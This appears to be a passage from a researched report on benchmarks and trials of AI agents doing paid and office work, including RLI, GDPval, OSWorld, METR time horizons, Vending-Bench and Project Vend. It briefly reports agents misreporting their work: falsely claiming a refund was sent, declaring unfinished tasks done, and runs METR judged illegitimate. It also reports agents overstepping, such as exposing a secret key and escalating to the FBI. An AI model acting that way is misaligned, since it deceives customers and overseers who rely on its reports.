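### Scoring a list of abilities

Another approach is to break intelligence into parts and measure each one. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and makes each worth 10% of the total score. They include knowledge, reasoning, perception and several kinds of memory. An AI with all the abilities of a well-educated person would score 100%. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Both models got zero for storing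 new long-term memories.

These scores predate Astra by almost a year, so they don't show how well current models would do. The method can also make a system seem close to AGI despite a serious gap that Ng's test would expose. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory would score 90%. In the call centre, it would forget each evening's corrections by the next morning and keep promising refunds that the company doesn't allow.

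If a system fails Ng's trial, separate scores on a list of abilities such as hearing, memory and reasoning would help the developer find out whether it misheard the callers, forgot the policy or reasoned badly. An overall verdict does not show this.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates a system's breadth and performance separately. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, which is close to Ng's standard of "a skilled human". But the scheme doesn't include a set of tasks, so someone still has to devise a test. Huxiu reports that DeepMind now describes AGI through a "cognitive profile" of a system's strengths and weaknesses across mental abilities. Huxiu contrasts this with OpenAI's emphasis on economic value and Chollet's on efficient learning, and complains that results based on such different definitions can't be combined into a single assessment.

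Huxiu also argues that the disagreement shows AGI has not arrived, since a system that had really reached AGI would end the dispute. That doesn't follow, because people who mean different things by "AGI" would still disagree about a system even if they knew everything it could do.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten tasks. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form a computer can check. According to the AGI Society, the two men treated success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

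Three of the ten tasks call for books, screenplays or discoveries good enough for a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. A system may fail only two tasks, so it must complete at least one of these three. Almost no human could do that, so this is a much higher standard than matching a skilled operator for a week. But none of the ten tasks is an ordinary job, and a system could conceivably win Brundage the bet and still do an ordinary job badly.

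The tasks have been public for two years, but most are hard to tune a system for. A developer can know that the test involves a new film without knowing which film. This approach falls between Ng's secret jobs and the published questions he criticises.

On 3 September, Marcus wrote that no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten as far as he knew, as quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. His assessment may already be too pessimistic. In July, OpenAI had pointed to GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. Within days of Marcus's post, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model had generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. According to the AGI Society,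 the proof was still under independent scrutiny on 10 September. These results don't show that AI can handle "almost any" game or every proof, but a Nobel-calibre discovery needs to happen only once, and the Navier–Stokes proof would arguably count as one if it holds up.

The AGI Society also distinguishes between the system that produced the proposed proof and the one that checked it, so Astra cannot take credit for both. Ng's test likewise requires a single system to do the whole job. A company that combined the best results of its different models would be claiming a set of abilities that none of them has on its own.

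### Which tests Astra has taken

In the AGI Society's September comparison, Astra has taken few of the tests researchers have proposed. An independent organisation has run it on ARC-AGI-3. For Turing's test, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other abilities researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence.

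Most of the remaining evidence is benchmark scores, many of them from OpenAI, and they vary widely. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. The OSWorld score matters more for Ng's test, in which every subject works through a computer all week and a skilled human would rarely get stuck using the software.

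The society's discussion of proposed tests includes Nilsson's 2005 employment test and a "coffee test" suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The discussion does not mention Ng's test.

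## Paid projects marked against professionals

The most direct way to find out whether an AI can do paid work is to give it some and compare the result with a professional's. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that does this, the best AI system now matches the professional on about one project in five. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best system in February 2026 already did at least as well as the professional on about three tasks in four. Most of the gap seems to come from the different kinds of work in the two benchmarks.

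### A project from the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Remote Labor Index* that they bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding a few dozen from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 fields. These had taken the professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some very long ones raise the average to 29 hours.

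For each project, an AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. In the first round, the agent was instructed not to ask questions.

One of the ten published projects is an apartment redesign. The client supplies a scanned floor plan in metric units, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. The client wants three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images and the 3D model behind them, and six furniture layouts with the main dimensions in feet and inches. One of the layouts also needs plans for lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and the new toilet. The freelancer reported 22 hours of work, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI.

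All these files have to agree with one another, because a builder can't work from images that show the same bathroom in different shapes. In a test round published in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but made it with an image generator. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that GPT-5.5's 3D model was malformed. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the three AI models in that round, but a client would not have accepted its version as finished work either.

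### Would a client accept it?

Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and ask whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They give it a 1 if the client would not accept it, a 2 if it is as good as the professional's and a 3 if it is better. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes for each project, but found that a design could meet the scheme's criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

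Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in the first round, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly everything failed. Two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' later checks are better evidence. They re-examined all the AI work that had passed and searched 50 random projects for work that had been wrongly failed, finding none. However, a sample of 50 can't rule out a wrongful failure rate as high as 5.8%, which is large compared with the top score of 2.5%.

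The evaluators know which version is the AI's, and their training covers the faults that AI work tends to have, so they may look harder for them. But they spent only about 11 minutes on each comparison. That was enough while most of the faults were obvious. As the work improves, they could start to miss mistakes that a client would discover only later, such as when a builder starts work.

An AI judge would be cheaper, but the one that the Center for AI Safety built passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in almost the right order. The researchers had tuned it on older models, where it matched the human verdicts overall. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, and current AI systems are bad at that.

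### From 6 projects to 51

At the launch, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Evaluators found poor quality in almost half of all the AI work and missing parts in more than a third. One video lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and simple data graphics. The projects Manus completed were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 together, or 1.2% of the total value.

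In the July 2026 round, Fable 5 reached 15.8%, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Clark's newsletter *Import AI 464* (2026), which quotes the announcement, both give 16.1% for Fable 5. The organisers therefore seem to have lowered the figure after publishing it, apparently without saying why.

The 16.1% figure may be higher because it left out a few projects that evaluators had not finished marking. No whole number of successes out of 240 projects gives 16.1%, since 38 make 15.8% and 39 make 16.25%, but 38 out of 236 does. The figure to use is 15.8%, which also appears in the ranking in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

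The newest ranking from Scale Labs puts Anthropic's Opus 5.5 first at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra second at 20.83% and Fable 5.1 third at 17.92%. Claude Fable 5.2 is not in the top three, which may only mean that nobody has scored it yet. Opus 5.5 and Astra are one project apart, at 51 and 50 out of 240. With that many projects, chance alone makes each score uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the order of the top three means little, but the rise from 6 projects to 51 is too large to be due to chance.

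Part of that rise comes from better working conditions. In the first round, agents typically had an hour, and their work cost an average of $2.34 per project. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent also played a demanding client and sent the work back for revision. But the models must have improved too. Brand and Burnham report that agents already had much more time and software when Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%. The three models in the July round worked under similar conditions, yet Fable 5 completed more than twice as many projects as GPT-5.5.

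### GDPval's office tasks

OpenAI started from occupations instead of finished projects. From the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy, it picked 44 occupations that involve doing much of the work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and either choose the one they prefer or call it a tie.

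One GDPval task is fairly close to Ng's call centre. The AI acts as a service representative at a government agency, answering a question about the Thrift Savings Plan, a retirement scheme for US federal employees. It has to find the rules on the web and write an email in reply, which an expert compares with a professional's email. The correspondent never writes back, whereas a caller might mention partway through that she has already retired, and the operator would have to start again.

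In February 2026, experts preferred the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to the professional's in 60% of comparisons and called 14% a tie, a total of 74%. Brand and Burnham suspected that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 would do even better, because it was well ahead of another version of GPT-5.2 when an outside group reran the public tasks. Newer models would probably score higher too. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not include GDPval in its table of professional benchmarks.

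### Why the scores differ so much

When the top score on GDPval was 74%, the top score on RLI was about 4%. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on RLI at a medium one.

Length alone probably explains little of the gap, even though RLI projects take people about four times as long on average. When the Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by how long the professional had needed, the AI models did no worse on the long ones. They finished some work, such as coding, in minutes when a person would need hours, but failed at tasks that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

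The choice of work explains more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well, and the finished work is usually in Microsoft Office files. Mazeika and colleagues left content writing and related categories out of RLI because AI could already do many of those projects. They also needed work that evaluators could inspect in a web browser, so RLI leans towards images, video, sound and 3D models. An agent has to look at or listen to such work to check it, and many of the first agents' failures happened because they couldn't do this well.

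So neither score estimates how much remote work AI can do. Putting the missing writing projects back into RLI would raise its automation rate, and adding video editing to GDPval would lower its win rate.

Software also made some difference. The RLI agents used Linux, which doesn't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to work with weaker substitutes. The scoring rules probably matter less, because both benchmarks count a tie with the professional as a success. But an RLI evaluator can fail a project as soon as they find one critical flaw, while a GDPval expert might overlook the flaw if the rest is better than the professional's version.

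### Agents' Last Exam

Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so some newer benchmarks have software do most of the marking. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses work that more than 250 experts had already completed, often over days or weeks. The tasks cover 55 fields and include laying out a circuit board, calculating legal fees from a billing register and analysing cancer data. A program compares the agent's files with the expert's. On many tasks, the agent must also meet a condition to get any credit. For example, instructions for a machine tool score zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the finished part would be.

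In the first results, the best agent fully passed 24% of the public tasks, and most agents passed none of the hardest ones. The researchers examined the failures of one agent, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and found that it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach in about three quarters of them. It often improvised a script when an expert would have used specialist software.

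Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives results for the current version of the test, which has 122 public tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, followed by Opus 5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 3.1 Pro at 43.4% each, and Astra at 42.6%. OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra, but its table doesn't show which version of the test it used or whether the figure includes partial credit, so the two Astra scores aren't comparable.

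These percentages also lack a human baseline. The programs check whether an agent reproduced what one expert did, and a second expert might not pass every check either.

### OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, tests AI agents on 108 everyday and professional computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim. To file the claim, the agent has to follow the company's guide, find receipts in an email account, match them with bank charges and look up employee details in an earlier report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the agent should claim. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency in the records and ask the user, played by another AI model, about it.

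A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task, and each task has about 27 checkpoints. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that the strict score counts only tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. The top entry in Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, Anthropic's Opus 5, has a partial score of 77.7% but a strict score of only 44.3%. Another entry for the same model at the same effort setting has a strict score of 31.4%.

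Astra's 72.6%, mentioned earlier, is a partial score and covers only tasks that work without internet access. Fable 5.1 has a strict score of 41.7%, but Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* notes that Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading. An employer would care more about the strict score, because the accounts department sends back a claim with one wrong code.

Unlike on RLI, models do worse here on longer tasks. In the first results, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. This may be because each step of an OSWorld task depends on the earlier ones, so a single missed detail spoils the result. An RLI project may take a person a long time simply because there is a lot to draw. Ng's week of connected work is more like OSWorld in this respect.

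The agents were also expensive. Opus 4.8, the best model in the first results, cost about $72 per task, more than twice what a $20-an-hour operator would earn in 1.6 hours. That would have exceeded the spending limit suggested earlier for Ng's trial. Some agents also did damage that a trial counting only finished tasks would not record. One uploaded a software project to a shared site as instructed, but exposed a secret access key in one of the files.

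OpenAI also lists AutomationBench among its tests of professional work. Astra scored 41.4% on it, compared with 31.4% for Fable 5.1 and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | Typical time for a person | How the work is marked | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours (average) | Three people decide whether a client would accept it | 21.25%, Opus 5.5 |
| GDPval | 7 hours (average) | Experts choose between the AI's work and a professional's | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro (February 2026) |
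| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Hours to weeks | Programs check it against an expert's files | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 1.6 hours (median) | Mostly programs; the agent must pass every checkpoint | 44.3%, Opus 5 |

### Work that the benchmarks miss

Ng's example would not have qualified for RLI. Mazeika and colleagues left out customer service, technical support, recruitment, project management and coaching. They wanted projects that one freelancer could finish alone, without talking to the client, and that evaluators could judge immediately. These rules make the marking practical, but they exclude most jobs that consist of dealing with people.

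Sun and colleagues sorted the tasks of earlier benchmarks into their own list of 55 fields. GDPval covered 16 of them, RLI 14, and SWE-bench, which contains only software repairs, 5. Together, 16 major benchmarks missed 13 fields. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55, unsurprisingly, since its makers drew up the list. Its coverage is also thin in places, with only two legal tasks and one in the social sciences among the 122 in the current version. The list contains only digital work, so it can't show how much of the whole labour market the benchmarks miss.

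### What the scores suggest about Ng's test

RLI and GDPval compare AI with skilled people, as Ng's test would, but RLI sets a higher human standard than his. It compares the AI with a different specialist on each project, so a typical freelancer would probably fail most of the 240 projects too. The researchers also kept only projects that the professional had completed successfully, so the human score is 100% by design, whereas the humans in Ng's test would make mistakes.

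In other ways, the benchmarks are easier than Ng's test. RLI and GDPval supply a complete brief and the necessary files, while a new employee often has to find out what the boss wants and whom to ask. The AI has no training to absorb, no colleagues to work with and no callers to calm down. OSWorld 2.0 comes closest to live communication, but only six of its 108 tasks test whether an agent knows when to ask the user something. RLI keeps 230 of its projects private, but developers still know what kind of work to expect.

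A low score on these benchmarks is therefore better evidence of how an AI would do on Ng's test than a high score is. An agent that fails about four out of five animation commissions, even with a complete brief, would probably fail Ng's test if the judge chose freelance animation as the job. A high score is harder to interpret, because so much of a job lies outside the benchmark tasks. Brand and Burnham expect that even an AI with near-perfect scores would still be an assistant, though a better one, and that people would still plan the work, delegate it and check the results.

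Feedback might improve the odds of passing. Revising the work for an AI critic already helped on RLI, and a human supervisor might help more. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but it had crude, rounded prongs around the stone. A supervisor could point that out, but RLI doesn't test whether the agent would then get the prongs right on another ring the next day.

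## Simulated workplaces and agents that work for days

Single projects like those on the Remote Labor Index leave out colleagues, interruptions and the need to remember earlier instructions. Researchers have studied these parts of a job by simulating a company, timing people on long tasks and leaving agents to run small ventures for weeks. AI agents have improved quickly at long tasks, but there is much less evidence that they learn from being corrected.

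### A company staffed by models

*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes TheAgentCompany, a fictional software start-up built to test AI agents on 175 tasks in areas such as programming, project management, finance and personnel. The agent works in a web browser, a code editor and a command line. The company's internal websites run real programs for storing code, sharing documents, tracking projects and chatting.

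Language models play the agent's colleagues. Each colleague has a name, a role and a list of responsibilities, and the agent can message them for information missing from the task description. In one finance task, the agent has to work out which director can settle an ambiguous question, then ask him.

Each task has several checkpoints worth points, which programs mark automatically where possible. The partial score for a task is

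0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × f

where f is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns three of four points therefore scores 37.5%, and the fourth point takes it to 100%.

The best model in the published comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and averaged 39.3% with partial credit. GPT-4o completed 8.6%. All these models are more than a year and a half old, so the scores don't show what current systems can do.

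The failures are more useful because they show what a simulated office can test. One agent asked a colleague called Alex whom to introduce itself to next. Alex named Chen Xinyi, and the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. Another agent couldn't find the right person in the chat program, so it gave another user that person's name. Some agents got stuck on a welcome message because they didn't click the "x" to close it. The models also did better at programming than at administrative and financial tasks, which most people would find easier. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because developers had concentrated on coding and because companies keep their administrative records private, so models have seen few of them.

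TheAgentCompany has no human baseline, so nobody knows how many of the tasks a new employee would complete. The environment also resets for each task, so an agent can't get to know its colleagues or use what they told it during an earlier task. Even so, a later benchmark, *TheMCPCompany* (2025), builds on TheAgentCompany because the older benchmark is closer to real work than other tests of agents.

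### How METR measures long tasks

METR measures how long a task an AI system can manage, in human working time. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result. An AI agent then tries each task six times.

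METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>b</sup>)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply the success rate falls. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. It describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

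Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's task set contained few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long people would need for those instead of timing them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

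METR has since added much longer tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially.

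An employer would want a system that succeeds more than half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes a METR report from May, which estimated that the best public models have a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, but reach 80% only on tasks that take an hour and a half. The curve through these two points has b equal to two thirds and predicts 90% success on tasks that take 27 minutes.

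There are several reasons to treat the exact horizons as rough:

- METR's reviewers judged that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes were illegitimate.
- People differ in speed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would turn 12 hours into about 5 or 28.
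- METR's averages leave out people who failed. Counting them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.
- A task that takes a person ten times as long isn't always much harder for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily.

The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time for horizons varied by less than 10% across the assumptions tested.

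### A week of invoices

Suppose an accounts clerk checks 40 batches of invoices in a week, and each batch takes an hour. METR would count the week as a one-hour task done 40 times, because the batches are separate. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't show that a model can do more than a day of this work at a time. The curve above predicts that a model with that horizon would succeed at 84% of one-hour tasks, so it would get about six of the 40 batches wrong.

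The six mistakes probably wouldn't be spread at random. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent did on tasks close to its horizon, which was a little over two hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If one supplier's invoices are of a kind the model always gets wrong, it will get them wrong every day.

A human clerk might make the same mistake on Monday, but after a supervisor explains on Tuesday that this supplier's discount comes off before tax, the clerk could be doing it correctly by Thursday. METR's tasks involve no supervisor and no second attempt that builds on the first, so a time horizon, however long, can't show whether the model would learn from the correction too. METR gives related reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do every job: most jobs involve other people, and a program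 can't score the results.

The measure is close to Ng's test in one respect. METR's professionals come to each task with little background, much like the skilled human in Ng's trial, though they don't get a training period.

### Real tasks inside AI companies

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

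OpenAI's figures from November suggest how often such an intern succeeds. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). The two announcements are compatible, because a system that can do a three-day task may still fail at many three-hour ones. An employer would need to know both how long a task the system can do and how often it succeeds.

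Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal figures with predictions based on benchmarks for the same models. At 80% success, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as those on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability, and METR hadn't measured them. He also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect system could never reach 80%. But it is believable that horizons are shorter on real tasks, since OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones.

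METR has had models try part of its own work, designing new tests of AI. Its staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The best recent models, such as Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

Epoch AI reached a similar verdict with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's capability index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. This is probably the best recent evidence about how a system would do in Ng's trial, because the employer judged the work by the standard it applies to staff. However, Epoch is a small research organisation, and its work may be harder than most office jobs.

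### Running a shop

Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can keep a simple business going. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of the start-up Andon Labs, gave each agent a simulated vending machine and $500. The agent orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee, with no human help. Each day's tasks are easy, but a run lasts for months of simulated time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, for five hours. But in its worst run, the model sold nothing and ended with less than it started with. Agents typically failed because they assumed a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and then never recovered. One agent decided the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger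 memory alone would not have prevented them.

Later models did better. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 finished a harder version, which covered a simulated year, with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000. Opus also told a customer that it had sent a refund when it hadn't, and scoring by the final bank balance would reward that kind of error.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried a real shop in Project Vend, the Claudius trial mentioned earlier, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the chat program Slack, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and let staff talk it into discounts.

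One exchange comes close to what Ng wants to test. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop the discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

In the second phase, described by Anthropic in December 2025, the shop mostly made money. Anthropic had switched to newer models, and had also added a customer database, better tools for checking prices and a second agent to act as chief executive. It found that making Claudius follow fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, helped a great deal. Much of the improvement therefore came from people redesigning the job around the agent. The trial rules suggested earlier would forbid this during the week. The shop was still easy to exploit. When *The Wall Street Journal* ran a version in its newsroom, reporters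 persuaded it to give stock away, including a games console, and it ended with a loss of more than $1,000.

### The AI Village

Most jobs, unlike managing a vending machine, involve working with others. In the AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, several AI agents each have their own computer and share a group chat and a goal. The first goal was to raise money for charity. Four agents worked on it for a couple of hours a day over 30 days, while the public watched and could give advice in the chat. The agents set up a donation page and a social media account, and raised about $2,000.

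The next goal was to write a story and share it with 100 people at a live event. Twenty-three people came to the event in a San Francisco park, and the agents needed a human volunteer to host it. They had earlier lost hours to a mailing list that one agent had made up and the others treated as real.

The amount of help makes the results hard to interpret. People may donate to a fundraiser or attend a party because an AI organised it, an advantage a human organiser wouldn't have. Sage also used models from early 2025. The Village is better evidence of what goes wrong over several weeks than of how well a current system would do.

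### Learning on the job

Ng complained in The Batch in November 2025 that the tools for learning from feedback were few and inefficient. A language model doesn't normally change while in use, so an agent that learns during the week has to do so another way.

The simplest way for an agent to remember earlier work is to write notes. Hermes Agent, a free agent released in February 2026, keeps one file about the user's preferences and another about lessons from earlier work, and the software adds both to the model's instructions each time it runs. In May, The Batch (2026) described how the agent also writes its own "skills", which are stored instructions for a type of task. After finishing a long job or fixing an error, the agent records the method that worked. A background program archives skills unused for 90 days and merges similar ones.

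The weakness is that the agent judges its own success. The agent in TheAgentCompany that never contacted Chen Xinyi treated its task as finished. If it had saved its method as a skill, it would have repeated the mistake. A supervisor's correction would prevent this, but only if the agent records it accurately and applies it in the right cases.

Some evidence suggests that notes help. In *Learning on the Job*, Yang and colleagues (2025) had an agent review its work after each part of a task and store what it learned. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent set a new record on TheAgentCompany, and it improved as it stored more experience. The lessons came from the agent's own reviews, so the study doesn't show how well it would respond to a manager. GPT-6 Astra also scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning, which suggests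 a similar benefit, at least within a single game.

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that 26.6% of people using OpenAI's Codex agent use skills, which are stored instructions. People can write and share skills themselves, which is closer to handing an employee a manual than to the employee learning. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. These figures measure what people ask for, and the agent may fail at an eight-hour task.

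Developers can also retrain the model itself. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Both problems are common in office work, and a supervisor who makes five corrections a day provides very little training data. The trial rules proposed earlier would also forbid retraining after the job is drawn, because the developer carries it out.

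A year later, Ng's "few" is out of date because memory files and skills have become ordinary features of agents, but his "inefficient" may still be accurate. A new clerk usually needs to hear about the supplier's discount once or twice, and can then guess that a similar supplier may need the same treatment. An agent with a good note may handle the first supplier correctly every time, perhaps more reliably than the clerk, but fail to make that guess about the second. Nobody seems to have published a trial that gave a current AI system and a new hire the same corrections for a week, so the size of the difference is unknown.

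## AI in call centres

Call-centre work is one of the few kinds of work that researchers have randomly assigned to AI systems or people. AI callers collected less debt than human callers in one large experiment, while AI interviewers did at least as well as human recruiters in another. Neither experiment gave the AI a week of training and correction, as Ng's test would. Companies that use AI on their customer lines rarely compare it fairly with their staff.

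### What a call demands

An operator has to hear, talk, search records and follow policy at the same time. *𝜏-voice*, a paper from Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, gives the example of a customer who calls from a busy street to change an account. The system mishears the name, so the identity check fails. It then has to ask for the spelling, recognise each letter over the traffic noise and run the check again. If it gets one letter wrong, it can't open the account, however well it follows the company's policies.

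The operator also has to know when to speak. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a simulated call about exchanging a jigsaw puzzle. The AI agent says "Hello!" while the customer is still explaining the problem. Later, when the customer cuts in to answer a question, the agent stops talking but then stays silent for five seconds. When the customer asks someone else to give them a moment, the agent replies. It correctly keeps talking when the customer says "mm-hmm".

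Call-centre work also depends on tone of voice. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* gives the example of a bank asking a customer whether they recognise a suspicious payment. A firm "yes" and a hesitant one look the same in a transcript, but a good operator would ask the hesitant customer another question. Many voice models still respond mainly to the words. Such a model may also be slow to detect that a caller is getting angry, which would delay any attempt to calm them down.

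### How quickly voice models answer

A conversation feels natural if replies start within about half a second, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. When OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026, it took 1.12 to 2.33 seconds to start replying, depending on how much it reasoned first. Some newer models are faster. The table shows four of the strongest current models and one from February 2026, with figures from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*.

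| Model | Delay before speaking | Handling of pauses and interruptions | Simulated service calls solved | Short live tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phonic 1.1 | 0.80 s | No score | 82.8% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 4 Live | 0.39 s | 94.5% | 75.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | 1.34 s | 94.9% | 74.5% | 88.3% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 s | 97.0% | 71.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 (February) | 0.81 s | 95.7% | 38.8% | 87.9% |

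The delays in the table are for answering spoken questions, and looking something up takes longer. *FDB v3 demo* reports average delays of about 4 to 10 seconds for six voice systems from around spring 2026 on tasks that required using other software. Human operators also keep callers waiting while they search, so this delay need not count against the machine if it tells callers why they are waiting.

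Voice models have become better at taking turns, but Ray and colleagues found a different serious fault in each of the three systems they tested early in 2026. xAI's system interrupted the customer almost once per turn. Google's system failed to respond to nearly a third of what customers said. OpenAI's system always responded, but it also responded to nearly every cough, "mm-hmm" and remark meant for someone else.

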